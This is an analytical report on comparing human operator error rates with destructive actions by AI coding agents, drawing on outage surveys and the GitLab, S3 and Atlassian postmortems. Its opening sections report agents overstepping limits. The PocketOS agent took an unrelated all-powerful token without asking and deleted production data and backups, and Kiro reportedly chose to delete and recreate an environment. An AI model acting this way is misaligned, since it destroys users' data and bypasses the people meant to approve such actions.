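# Human operator error rates as a baseline for destructive actions by AI agents

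## What a human baseline would have to measure

AI agents are language models that can use tools to run commands, edit files and call cloud services, often without a person approving each step. Software companies now give them work on live systems that administrators and developers used to do by hand, and some agents have destroyed data while doing it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database (the live one that customers depend on) and all backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours.

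A common reply is that people delete databases too. In the blog post *AI didn't delete your database, you did*, a developer recalls deleting the main line of a company's code by hand in 2010, and blames the PocketOS loss on whoever left such a dangerous command accessible. The developer argues that a person would eventually have used it if the agent hadn't. Amazon made a similar argument in February 2026, after the Financial Times linked an outage in Amazon's cloud business to the company's coding agent, Kiro. Amazon attributed the outage to a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and said that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action".

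"Could occur" is a claim about possibility that few people would dispute. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* accepts that a person could have made the same error, but responds that no person did. Neither remark is about how often such errors happen. Amazon did address frequency in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, where the Financial Times reported that the company had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon's statement did not include the two rates needed to check that claim, which are the rate for agents and a baseline rate at which people cause the same kind of event under comparable conditions.

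### Destructive actions and operator errors

A destructive action is a command or call that deletes, overwrites or disables data or running systems and that nobody can undo from the same console. The definition includes overwriting because agents overwrite data at least as often as they delete it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files and found that 44% were writes (such as emptying a file or replacing real content with invented data) and 39% were deletions. The other 17% were leaks of passwords and keys, which fall outside the definition. In cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover the data, 40% ended in total or partial permanent loss.

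The 2010 deletion described in the blog post was reversible. It happened in a version-control system, which keeps earlier states of the code, and the lead developer undid it with a command the same day. It was a human error but not a destructive action in the sense just given, so it is a poor comparison for a lost database.

An operator error is an action or omission by a person running an IT system that departs from what that person or the procedure intended and contributes to a failure. Operator errors and destructive actions overlap only in part. For example, somebody who forgets to renew a security certificate can take a website down without deleting anything. The psychologist James Reason, in the chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* of his book *The Human Contribution*, considers omissions the most frequent type of error. A count of operator errors will therefore include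 many events with no counterpart among an agent's deletions, and using the full count as the baseline would make people look more destructive than they are.

### Shares, rates and exposure

Many of the figures people quote about human error in IT are shares, meaning the fraction of failures that someone attributes to a given cause. A rate, by contrast, is the number of events divided by the exposure, which is the amount of activity that could have produced them, counted in commands, tasks, changes, hours or organisation-years.

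The percentage of outages caused by people doesn't show how many outages they cause or the rate per system change. Suppose two firms each attribute 80% of their outages to people. The smaller firm has 5 outages a year, so its staff cause 4. The larger has 50, so its staff cause 40. If the smaller firm makes 1,000 changes to its systems in a year and the larger makes 20,000, the larger firm has the lower rate, with 2 human-caused outages per 1,000 changes compared with 4 at the smaller firm.

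The share of outages caused by people can also change when their behavior doesn't. If the smaller firm replaces failing hardware and so prevents its one outage not caused by people, the human share rises from 80% to 100%, though staff still cause 4 outages a year.

Epidemiologists make the same distinction between a cause's share of deaths and the risk of dying from it. *Gordis Epidemiology* describes two communities in which heart disease accounts for 10% and 20% of deaths. The risk of dying from it is 3 per 1,000 people in both, because overall mortality is twice as high in the first. Sometimes researchers can get only shares. Most operators of automated vehicles publish no mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares only the mix of crash types. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers,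 depending on the definitions. Jang states that this comparison cannot show which group crashes more often.

### Slips and mistakes

Human errors differ in kind as well as in number, and James Reason sorts them by what the person meant to do. An error in carrying out a correct plan is a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. Carrying out a wrong plan as intended is a mistake. A doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who prescribes the usual dose to a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that such patients need an adjusted one, has made a mistake.

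The developer in 2010 made a slip by editing the wrong earlier command when trying to remove a duplicate folder. The best-known human deletion was also a slip. In 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab removed a directory on the wrong database server. Slips like these are wrong-target errors, in which someone carries out a correct operation on the wrong machine, path, account or environment.

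The agent cases look more like mistakes. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, the PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment, a test area separate from the live system, when it met a credential that did not match. It searched for a fix without stopping to ask, found an access token with unlimited powers in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live storage volume. An anonymous source told the Financial Times, as TechTarget reports, that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon disputed parts of the newspaper's report. If the source was right, the error was in the agent's plan, not in how it carried the plan out.

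The distinction matters for comparing people and agents because a safeguard against one kind of error may do nothing about the other. Requiring the user to retype the database's name will stop many people who have the wrong window open, but it will not stop a person or agent that has concluded the database should be deleted. Reason, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, also considers mistakes much harder to detect than slips, and people may argue about them even after the event.

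### Four conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison has to hold four things equal:

- the event counted
- the exposure
- the working conditions, meaning permissions, guardrails and the difficulty of the task
- the thoroughness of the counting

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) arrive at a similar list from studying automated driving. They think the same questions arise for autonomous agents, but leave open how far their scheme applies there.

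The event to count is a destructive action that the owner of the data or system did not want. Counting by command alone would include harmless deletions. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who ran coding agents with approval prompts switched off, in environments that held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents issued DROP TABLE, the instruction that deletes a database table, against production systems. Both deleted temporary tables that the developer had made shortly before and intended to rebuild, and reviewers found the deletions authorised and harmless. Anyone searching the logs for dangerous commands would count two mishaps even though there was no damage. Human administrators also drop temporary tables, and nobody writes an incident report about it.

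The human and agent errors being compared also have to match in severity. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for studies of automated vehicles, warns against extrapolating from minor crashes to severe ones, since the contributing factors may differ. By the same reasoning, how often an agent spoils a configuration file is weak evidence of how often it would destroy a production database.

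*Gordis Epidemiology* requires that everyone in the denominator of a death rate be capable of entering the numerator, and the same rule applies to destructive actions. An agent confined to a laptop with no production credentials cannot delete a production database, so including its commands in the denominator would lower the agents' rate for a reason unrelated to how well they work. Dividing human deletions by all of a company's employees, including its accountants, would likewise make the administrators' rate look too low.

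The choice of unit can then decide the result. Imagine that a person and an agent each cause one mishap per 1,000 tasks, that the person uses 10 commands per task and the agent 100, and that the agent finishes ten times as many tasks in an hour. Per task they are equal. Per command the agent's rate is a tenth of the person's, and per hour it is ten times as high. (Where the exposure is attempts at one given task, the rate is an error probability, the chance of an error each time somebody tries it.)

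The "people do this too" argument is strongest when it concerns working conditions. Reason holds that an error's outcome depends largely on circumstances and much less on the psychology behind it. The same kind of slip that makes someone switch on the kettle instead of the toaster could be serious at the controls of a nuclear power plant. At PocketOS, the token could do anything, the older interface that the agent called lacked a safety check that newer tools have, and the backups sat on the same volume as the data. A person with that token might have done the same damage with one wrong call. But working conditions also limit what human error rates can show. Guardrails are technical limits, such as permissions or confirmations, that stop an error from doing damage, and a low human error rate at a well-guarded firm may be due as much to them as to the staff. Amazon made peer review mandatory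 for production access after its outage. Comparing an agent that worked without such a check with engineers who work with one would largely measure the effect of the check. Task difficulty similarly distorts the comparison if people keep the delicate jobs for themselves or give agents the ones they cannot solve.

Differences in how thoroughly errors are counted are the hardest for researchers to correct afterwards. Reason writes that most errors have no consequences and that many go unnoticed even by the person who made them. Human errors at a keyboard tend to come to light when something breaks. An agent's commands are usually logged, so a researcher can read thousands of them and count the near misses as well. This difference makes agents look worse. There can also be a bias in the agents' favor, because the company that runs them usually holds the fullest logs and, as Lin and colleagues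 point out, may have an interest in the answer.

### The driving benchmark

Road safety has a baseline that comes close to meeting these conditions. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in four American urban areas between 2021 and 2024. The task was the same for both, driving on public roads other than freeways, and exposure was measured in miles, about 50 million for Waymo and 222 billion for people. Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, and human drivers were in about 900,000, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 0.32 of the human rate (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). The human crashes came from state police records and Waymo's from reports that federal rules require companies to file. Companies had to report contact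 too slight for most people to call the police about, whereas more than half of American crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police. To make the two sources comparable, the researchers read the narratives of 736 incidents involving automated vehicles from several companies and set aside the 78% that they judged a reasonable person would not have reported. Insurers' files provide a separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for the general driving population.

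Even with figures this good, someone has to choose which humans to measure against. The human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe". They treat how people actually drive and how well a person could drive as separate, legitimate benchmarks. For database work, the choice is between everyone who holds production credentials and a trained administrator following a procedure. There is no public record of exposure for either group comparable to the mileage figures.

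## What outage surveys say about human error

Researchers know more about outages than about how often operators have the chance to cause one, because companies notice outages, write them up and answer surveys about them. Nearly all the resulting figures are shares of outages attributed to human error. They range from 4% to 92%, largely because researchers disagree about what counts as human error.

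### Uptime's 2026 figures

The Uptime Institute certifies data centres and surveys the people who run them. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) draws on two of these surveys. The resiliency survey of early 2026 had more than 450 respondents from companies that run data centres, and mostly covers outages of IT services from any cause. The annual survey of 2025 had more than 800 respondents and mostly covers outages of the data centres themselves.

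In the resiliency survey, Uptime asked respondents how much human error had contributed to any significant, serious or severe outage at their organisation in the past three years. A significant outage, the mildest of the three, disrupts customers or users but costs little or nothing. Of the 220 who answered, 92% said human error had contributed (31% called it a major contributor, 30% a moderate one and 31% a minor one) and 8% said it had not.

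That 92% is a share of organisations. Donnellan and colleagues also present it as a share of outages, writing that human error is a factor in nine out of ten, but the survey answers cannot support that claim. An organisation that had five significant outages, only one of which involved human error, would still count towards the 92%.

Uptime also asked how human error had contributed, allowing up to three answers. Of 199 respondents, 59% chose staff failing to follow procedures and 36% chose incorrect processes or procedures, the two most common answers. Other options included too few staff and flaws in the data centre's design. Several of these fall outside operator error as defined earlier. A technician who follows a bad procedure has not departed from it, and a design flaw may come from someone who never ran the system. Even the most common answer is hard to interpret, since it covers both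 forgetting a step and skipping it on purpose.

Uptime treats human error as a contributing factor rather than a root cause, because it is often hard to say where the error lies. When a misconfigured update takes a system down, the origin could be a software defect, a wrong change or a failed test, and a defect may have survived because somebody missed it. A generator may fail to start because of a mistake during maintenance, but companies usually record this as a power failure. In the annual survey, Uptime asked 96 respondents for the primary cause of their latest impactful outage. Power came first with 45%, and human error was not among the categories. The human share is therefore zero or 92%, depending on which of Uptime's questions is used.

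### How the definition moves the share

Older studies give lower shares than 92%. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) analysed failures of more than 2,000 computer systems designed to keep running when a part failed, all made by Gray's employer, Tandem. Customers reported 166 failures in seven months. Gray excluded recurring faults in new products and failures of unduplicated discs, which left 107.

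*Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) used internal problem reports to study 138 failures visible to users at three large internet services, which it calls Online, Content and ReadMostly. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) used 1,247 news stories and public postmortems to study 597 outages between 2009 and 2015 at 32 services, including Gmail, Netflix and Dropbox.

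The *Introduction* to Google's book on site reliability engineering, the company's approach to running large systems, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. This broader figure is a rule of thumb based on Google's experience, and the chapter gives no sample or time period for it.

| Source | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gray | Operators' own actions | 9% of failures |
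| Gray | Operators' actions, maintenance and configuration | 42% of failures |
| Oppenheimer and colleagues | An operator was the first "component" to fail, misconfiguration included | Close to Gray's 42% at two of three services |
| Gunawi and colleagues | A public report explicitly blames a person | 6% of outages with a known cause |
| Gunawi and colleagues | The same, plus all upgrade and configuration problems | About a third of outages with a known cause |
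| Google | Any change to a live system | Roughly 70% of outages |
| Donnellan and colleagues | Human error was a major contributor | 31% of organisations |
| Donnellan and colleagues | Human error was at least a minor contributor | 92% of organisations |

Gray's 42% covers system administration, which includes maintenance (25 points), operators' actions (9) and configuration (8). Gray put a question mark beside the 9% because he suspected that operators were less likely to report failures they had caused themselves. The maintenance figure is also uncertain, because Gray attributed a failure to maintenance if it happened while someone was servicing or extending the system. Sometimes the person had clearly typed the wrong command or unplugged the wrong module (the latter a wrong-target error), but usually the evidence was circumstantial.

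Later accounts tend to lose these distinctions. Connect2NonStop's *NonStop Trends and Wins* (2025), a trade article about the successors of Tandem's machines, repeats Gray's breakdown and says of the administration category that "we can say human error". That reading counts every failure during maintenance as human error.

Oppenheimer and colleagues treated operators as one component of the system, alongside hardware, software and networks, and attributed each failure to the first component to go wrong. Gray had attributed it to the last component in the chain of faults, but they think this made little difference because most of the chains in their data were short. Operator error was the leading cause of failure at Online and Content. At all three services, more than half of the operator errors behind failures were misconfigurations, so a study that counted configuration errors separately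 would have attributed a much smaller share of failures to operators. At ReadMostly, where staff made fewer day-to-day changes, network problems caused 76% of failures.

The same study shows that people can cause a large share of outages without erring especially often, partly because redundancy protects less against their errors than against other faults. Online and Content logged 501 component failures in the main study period, and only 96 of them became failures that users could notice. Hardware and software problems outnumbered operator errors among the component failures, but spare machines and duplicate software usually absorbed the hardware and software faults. Redundancy offered little protection against operator errors because operators tended to work on files that affected the whole service or a large part of it.

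The share of outages attributed to human error also depends on whether researchers count incidents or customer-minutes lost. In a study of the American telephone network cited by Oppenheimer and colleagues, D. R. Kuhn blamed human error for more than half of the incidents but only about 30% of the customer-minutes lost.

Gunawi and colleagues found the lowest human share, 4%, because they labelled an outage as human error only when it was reported as such. If a company blamed a "configuration problem", they labelled the outage as configuration and did not guess whether a person or a program was responsible. The 4% is 14 of 340 cause labels, and an outage could carry several labels. Only 242 of the 597 outages had a known cause, and the 14 are 6% of those.

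The same data give a much larger figure if upgrades and configuration are counted as human error. Upgrades account for 54 labels and configuration for 34, which brings the total with human error to 102. Some outages carry more than one of these labels, so the total represents 81 to 86 separate outages, about a third of the 242. This count overstates human error because software bugs corrupted some of the configurations. But people planned and started many of the upgrades, so leaving out all the upgrade and configuration outages would understate it.

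Two of the cases show how arbitrary the boundary can be. Gunawi and colleagues discuss one under human error, in which an operator returned repaired storage machines to a cluster without switching on their protection, and the system reformatted them. They discuss the other under upgrades, in which a faulty upgrade script reinstalled machines that held active data. In both cases a system wiped machines in use because of something a person had done or written. Gunawi and colleagues acknowledge that automation moves some errors from people to scripts, but they still read their 4% as good news compared with the much higher rates of 15 years earlier. Their narrow labelling could explain much of that drop without any improvement in how people work.

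Google's 70% has the widest definition. It covers changes that worked as intended but exposed an old bug, and many changes that software made automatically. The figure is still informative about exposure, because Oppenheimer and colleagues also found that most operator errors occurred while staff were upgrading, replacing or extending something. The number of changes may therefore be a better denominator for operator error than hours on duty.

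More recent public data has not settled the matter. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that configuration errors are the leading cause in failure reports from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. But about 46% of the events had no stated cause, and Amazon gave one for only 2.1% of its events. The term "configuration error" also doesn't specify who or what got the configuration wrong.

### The same share at very different rates

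Even with an agreed definition, the share of outages caused by human error doesn't show how often human error causes an outage. According to Gray's Tandem study, hardware, software and operations each caused failures less than 1/500 as often on Tandem's machines as on conventional ones, yet each accounted for about the same share of failures on both.

Among the internet services, Content had 56 failures in three months and Online had 61 in twelve. If operator error accounted for a similar share of failures at each, Content's staff would have caused failures more than three times as often as Online's.

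In Uptime's data, the proportion of organisations reporting an outage in the previous three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025. Uptime has historically estimated that human error played some part in two-thirds to four-fifths of major outages, and the latest figure is 92%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but even if the share has risen, this need not mean more errors, because outages have become rarer.

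### An estimate per organisation-year

Uptime's annual survey can be used to estimate a rough outage rate per organisation-year (one organisation operating for one year). Half of the 754 respondents said their organisation had had an impactful outage in the past three years. Of that half, 18% graded their worst outage as significant, 7% as serious and 3% as severe, a total of 28%. About 14% of all the organisations therefore had at least one outage that was significant or worse in those three years.

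Dividing 14% by three years would slightly understate the rate, because an organisation with two such outages counts only once. The usual correction assumes that outages strike at random and at a constant rate, r, per year. The probability of getting through three years without one is then e^(−3r). Since 86% of the organisations did so,

r = −ln(0.86) / 3 ≈ 0.050

That is one significant or worse outage per 20 organisation-years. Multiplying that rate by the 92% who saw at least a minor human contribution gives 0.046 outages per organisation-year, or one per 22 organisation-years. Multiplying the same rate by the 31% who called human error a major contributor gives 0.016, or one per 64.

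Among the older studies, only Gray's gives a comparable figure. Tandem's customers reported 41 critical mistakes by administrators in over 1,300 system-years, about 0.03 per system-year. This rate lies between the two estimates only by coincidence, since one organisation may run many systems, and it has the same uncertainty about definitions. Operators' own actions accounted for 9% of 107 failures, or about ten events, which is less than 0.01 per system-year. Gray believed that customers reported only about half of all failures, which would make the true rates higher. The counts also include only mistakes that brought down a machine designed to survive faults. Gray was sure that operators had made many more, most of them harmless.

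### What is wrong with the estimate

With 754 respondents, sampling error would move the 0.05 only to between about 0.04 and 0.06. Combining two surveys is a bigger problem, because the outage rate comes from the annual survey and the human share from the resiliency survey, which uses a broader definition of an outage. Only 19% of respondents to the resiliency survey reported no IT service outage in three years, compared with 50% who reported no outage in the annual survey. In the resiliency survey, 129 respondents also reported a significant or worse outage caused by power problems. If they all came from the roughly 450 data-centre operators, they make up about 29% of that group, twice the 14% that the annual survey gives for all causes together. The same formula would convert that 29% to 0.11 per organisation-year for power alone. A baseline built entirely on the resiliency survey could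 therefore be at least twice as high.

The formula probably underestimates the average outage rate. It accounts for repeated outages correctly only if every organisation has the same underlying rate, and some are surely more prone to outages than others. For example, if each of the affected 14% had two significant outages in the three years, the average would be 0.28 / 3, or about 0.093 per organisation per year.

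Multiplying by 92% biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because it treats a share of organisations as a share of outages. The 31% is no more reliable as a lower limit. An organisation could call human error a major contributor because of one outage out of several, while a "moderate" contribution could still have been necessary for the failure. The answers are also opinions, given anonymously and often from memory. Uptime rates the accuracy of its own surveys as fair to good and warns that answers may vary with the respondent's role. Its figures also don't separate staff who were using AI tools from those who were not.

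The surveys also measure exposure crudely, because an organisation with three administrators counts as much as one with three thousand. Only a rate per attempted task or per change could correct for that.

The surveyed population is also a poor match for the work that companies give to AI agents. Power is the leading cause of impactful data-centre outages in Uptime's annual survey, but it accounts for 6% of the cause labels that Gunawi and colleagues assigned to online services. Much of the human error in a data centre involves physical equipment. In late 2025, for example, a procedural error during maintenance of a cooling system led to an 11-hour outage that disrupted trading systems at the exchange operator CME. A coding agent that edits files and calls cloud services has no equivalent task.

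The estimate's most serious fault is that it counts outages rather than destructive actions. Most outages destroy nothing. Gunawi and colleagues found data loss in only 2% of the impacts they recorded. Applying that 2% to the estimates above would reduce them to between one per 1,100 and one per 3,200 organisation-years. This calculation is too rough to use as a baseline, because the 2% covers outages from every cause and only those that became public, but it shows that the choice of event could change the answer fifty-fold. Data loss can also happen without any command. Donnellan and colleagues list ten major outages of 2025, and the only one they describe as a permanent loss of data followed a battery fire at a South Korean government facility.

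Some outages involve destructive actions without any loss of data. An operator at Online accidentally shut down three of the six front-end servers for one group of users. Nobody could restart them remotely, so someone had to travel to the site, and those users had degraded service for 37 minutes.

Other destructive actions never appear in outage figures. While Oppenheimer and colleagues were doing their research, one of the services lost its entire problem-tracking database. Its tape backups had not run for a year and a half because of a configuration problem that staff considered a low priority. One evening the disk with the main copy failed, and later that night an operator who didn't know about the failure wiped and reinstalled the machine that held the only remaining copy. Oppenheimer and colleagues considered both the neglected backups and the reinstallation to be operator errors, though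 understandable ones. They left the incident out of their statistics because the database served the company's own staff, so its loss could not directly affect customers.

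## Two human errors in detail: GitLab and Amazon S3 in 2017

Researchers rely on postmortems, the accounts that companies write after an incident, to learn what a person did at the keyboard and why it did so much damage. Survey answers do not show these details. Two of the best-known postmortems describe destructive actions taken four weeks apart in early 2017.

### GitLab's database

GitLab hosts code and project-tracking tools for software developers. In January 2017 its website ran on one primary database server, which handled all the traffic, and a secondary server that kept a live copy in case the primary failed. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the trouble began with a sharp rise in database load at about 19:00 UTC. Part of the load was probably spam, and another part came from a background job to delete a GitLab employee's account. Staff had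 accidentally scheduled the account for removal after a troll reported it for abuse.

By about 23:00 the secondary had fallen so far behind that the primary had discarded records the secondary needed to catch up. Engineers had to rebuild the copy by hand, which meant emptying the secondary's data directory and running a program to copy the database across. One of them wiped the directory on the secondary, as intended, and started the program, which hung without a useful message. The engineers raised a limit on connections, but the database would not restart until they lowered another setting, which had been far too high for almost a year. After the restart, the copying program still hung.

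At about 23:30 an engineer guessed that the failed attempts had left files in the secondary's directory and decided to wipe it again, but ran the command on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped it after a second or two, by which time about 300 GB had been deleted. GitLab (2017) reported in a first account the next day that about 4.5 GB remained. The engineer had planned to sign off at around 23:00 local time but stayed on because of the replication problems, and was getting frustrated.

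This wrong-target slip followed from a mistake. The engineer thought the copying program was stuck, but it normally waits silently until the primary starts sending data. One absent colleague knew this, but neither GitLab's own instructions nor the program's documentation made it clear. A second wipe would have been pointless even on the right server. The contrast between human slips and agents' faulty plans is therefore less sharp than a brief account of this case suggests.

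A working backup could have made the loss much smaller. GitLab's systems were supposed to upload a copy of the database to Amazon's storage service every day, but the engineers found the folder empty. The backup program was an older version than the database, so it stopped with an error each time. The receiving mail server rejected the error notices because they lacked a required signature. GitLab had not enabled its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough. It also did not test the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so.

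About six hours before wiping the primary, the same engineer had taken a snapshot for an unrelated test, and this saved most of the data. Without it, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of data. Copying the data back from slow disks took around 18 hours, and the site was down for about as long. GitLab estimated that it lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The customers' code survived because GitLab stored it separately, and staff later used it to recreate the missing projects in basic form.

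GitLab then began taking hourly snapshots and planned a command prompt that would show engineers more clearly which server they were using. It decided against blocking dangerous commands, reasoning that a safer delete command would protect against one kind of accident but not disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data.

### Amazon S3

S3 is the file-storage service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and many websites and other AWS services depend on it. On the morning of 28 February 2017, S3 engineers were investigating why its billing system was running slowly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, at 9:37 Pacific time an authorised employee following an established playbook (a written procedure) ran a command meant to remove a small number of servers from a subsystem used in billing. The employee entered one of the inputs incorrectly, and the command removed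 a larger set of servers. This sounds like a typing slip, though AWS doesn't rule out that the employee believed the wrong value was correct.

The extra servers supported two other subsystems. The index subsystem keeps track of where every stored object in the region is, and the placement subsystem allocates space for new ones. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 could not serve requests during the restart. AWS had not fully restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously since then, and the restart took longer than expected. Some customers could read and delete files again from 12:26, but no one could upload new files until the placement subsystem recovered at 13:54, 4 hours and 17 minutes after the command. For the first two hours, staff could not update the status of individual services on AWS's public status page,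 because the tool for editing it depended on S3.

The S3 command caused an outage without losing any data. It still counts as a destructive action because it disabled running systems, but a baseline limited to data loss would exclude it.

AWS later changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. It also began checking whether its other tools had similar limits. AWS added these safeguards where the error had occurred, while GitLab concentrated on recovery.

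### Atlassian's customer sites

In the third case, engineers ran a script with the wrong identifiers rather than typing a command on the wrong machine. In April 2022, engineers at Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking and document-sharing tools Jira and Confluence, wanted to delete an obsolete app from customers' sites with an existing script. Atlassian (2022) explains in its post-incident review that the team requesting the deletion supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the app. The deletion interface accepted both kinds and did not warn which it was about to delete. On 5 April, the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes.

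The engineers had followed the company's normal checks. Colleagues reviewed which interface the script called and how, but did not check the identifiers. Testing in the staging environment could not reveal the problem because the identifiers did not exist there. A first production run on 30 sites went correctly because the identifiers for those sites dated from before the misunderstanding. TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022) quotes an earlier company statement that the script, which could either mark data for deletion or delete it permanently, had also run in the wrong mode.

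Atlassian's monitoring detected nothing, because the deletions went through a standard workflow. The first customer complained eight minutes after the script started, while it was still deleting sites. Staff did not connect the complaint with the script until 08:53 UTC, 75 minutes after the script started. The deletion had also removed contact details, so most of the affected customers could not use the normal support form.

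Atlassian had sound backups but no way to restore hundreds of sites at once. Its first method took about 70 steps and 48 hours for each batch, and engineers had to devise a faster one partway through. Some customers waited up to 14 days. According to Atlassian, none permanently lost more than five minutes of data.

### How the three compare

| | GitLab, 2017 | Amazon S3, 2017 | Atlassian, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
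| Action | Wipe a database directory | Remove servers | Delete an app by script |
| Intended target | The secondary server | A few servers used in billing | An obsolete app on each site |
| Actual target | The primary server | A larger set, including servers for two other subsystems | 883 entire sites |
| Missing guardrail | A clear sign of which server the engineer was on | A minimum-capacity check | A check on whether an identifier meant an app or a site |
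| Time to notice | A second or two | Not published | 8 minutes to the first complaint, 75 to find the cause |
| Reversibility | Restored in about 18 hours, about six hours of data lost | Restored in just over 4 hours, no data loss reported | Restored in up to 14 days, at most five minutes of data lost |

In both cases, someone with the right permissions ran an operation that the company considered normal, and it affected something they had not meant to touch. A similar accident happened at a less prominent organisation, the University of Cambridge. Its *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019) describes how an old backup ended up on the university's live code server instead of the test copy created for it. An unrelated load spike hid the early signs for several minutes.

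The amount of data lost depended on the backups rather than on how quickly staff noticed the error. GitLab's engineer realised within seconds, yet GitLab lost far more data than Atlassian, whose staff took over an hour to find the cause. Poor backups also made the damage worse at PocketOS. If researchers counted only permanent losses of more than an hour of data, GitLab's would be the only one of the three human errors in the baseline. Such a count would measure how well companies keep backups as much as how carefully their staff work.

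Atlassian's case also raises the question of whose error to count. The engineers ran the script as requested, with the identifiers they had received, but the request contained the error. A study of what people type would therefore miss it, while a study of whole organisations would count it as a serious operator error.

### Why blameless postmortems are hard to count

None of the three companies blames the employee in its account. This follows the convention of the blameless postmortem, in which writers look for causes in systems and procedures. Google's *Postmortem Culture* traces the approach to healthcare and aviation, and asks writers to assume that everyone involved meant well and acted correctly on the information they had.

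The case for it is practical. Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, an essay about the online marketplace's engineering practices, argues that engineers who expect punishment will withhold details the company needs to understand the failure, so the company will probably repeat it. The essay treats human error as an effect of deeper weaknesses in the organisation.

GitLab's experience fits this argument. Its chief executive, Sid Sijbrandij, told the magazine Increment that the engineer reported the error in the company's chat several minutes before the monitoring raised an alarm. The engineer also put their name in the public incident record, and argued for keeping it there when Sijbrandij suggested removing it.

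The same convention makes human error hard to count, because the official cause is usually a system. Atlassian states that "people don't cause incidents" and that systems allow mistakes. GitLab analysed its outage by asking "why" five times. The site was down because someone had deleted the primary's data, and someone was deleting data because replication had stopped. Replication had stopped because of the load, the load came partly from a job deleting an employee's account, and that job existed because of a troll's report. In these five steps, GitLab never asked why the engineer was on the wrong server. If the outage were classified by the last answer, it would be counted as a problem with handling abuse reports, not as a human error.

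A later outage at GitLab is harder still to classify. On 30 November 2022 an engineer ran a routine task from a local development environment, and the tool applied it to production. It deleted a core component of the database system, and practically all traffic to GitLab.com failed. The template for GitLab's *Incident review for 2022-11-30* says that a root cause can "never be a person". The completed review attributes the outage to "an unfortunate series of events" and unexpected behavior by the tool, and answers no to whether a change triggered the incident. The field for past events with the same root cause is blank. The 2017 deletion had also struck the live database with an operation intended for somewhere else, but a tally based on the review's answers would not connect the two.

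Larger collections of postmortems have the same gap. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* classifies outages from a sample of thousands of postmortems written between 2010 and 2017. Releases of new software triggered 37% and releases of new configurations 31%. Their total is close to Google's rule of thumb that changes cause roughly 70% of outages. The eight listed triggers add up to 100%, and none is an operator's wrong command. The S3 outage might have been classified under capacity management (5%). Human error is also not among the five leading root causes, the largest of which is software (41%). *Incident Review*, GitLab's current rules for postmortems, lists five types of cause, including one for incidents caused by users but none for errors by staff.

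Researchers could avoid relying on these categories by reading the narratives and applying a single definition, much as Teoh and colleagues did with crash reports. Blameless postmortems often describe the human action in detail even when they do not call it a cause. Amazon never uses the term "human error" in its S3 summary, but it writes that someone entered an input incorrectly. Other cases would need a judgment. The 2022 GitLab outage, for example, counts as operator error only if running a tool that behaves unexpectedly is an error. With consistent rules, researchers could produce a usable count of errors, but not a rate.

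### The missing exposure

An error rate can't be calculated without knowing how often people performed the same operation without trouble, and that figure is missing. AWS writes that it has relied on removing and replacing capacity since S3 was launched, but does not say how many removals there have been. S3 opened in 2006, nearly eleven years before the outage. If staff had removed servers once a week, that would make about 570 removals. At ten a day it would be about 40,000. One serious error would then mean a rate of 1 in 570 or 1 in 40,000, a seventyfold difference that comes entirely from the assumed number of removals.

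Even with the exact number of removals, the error rate would be very uncertain. If serious errors occur independently and at a constant rate, a single observed event is compatible with a true average of about 0.03 to 5.6 events over the same period (a 95% confidence interval), a range of more than 200-fold. There may also have been more than one error. AWS designs S3's subsystems to lose significant capacity with little or no effect on customers, so an employee could have removed too many servers on an earlier occasion without anyone outside the company noticing.

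An error rate calculated from postmortems would be misleading, even when they mention successes, as the GitLab and Atlassian accounts do. A GitLab engineer had wiped the correct server earlier that night, so one of two wipes hit the wrong target. Atlassian's script had one good production run and one bad one, which is also an error rate of one in two. Counted by sites, it deleted the wrong thing 883 times out of 913, or 97% of the time. These figures are implausibly high as normal error rates for administrators. The successes were recorded only because a failure followed, and an account of two attempts that include a failure will always give an error rate of at least 50%, even if the true error probability is one in 10,000.

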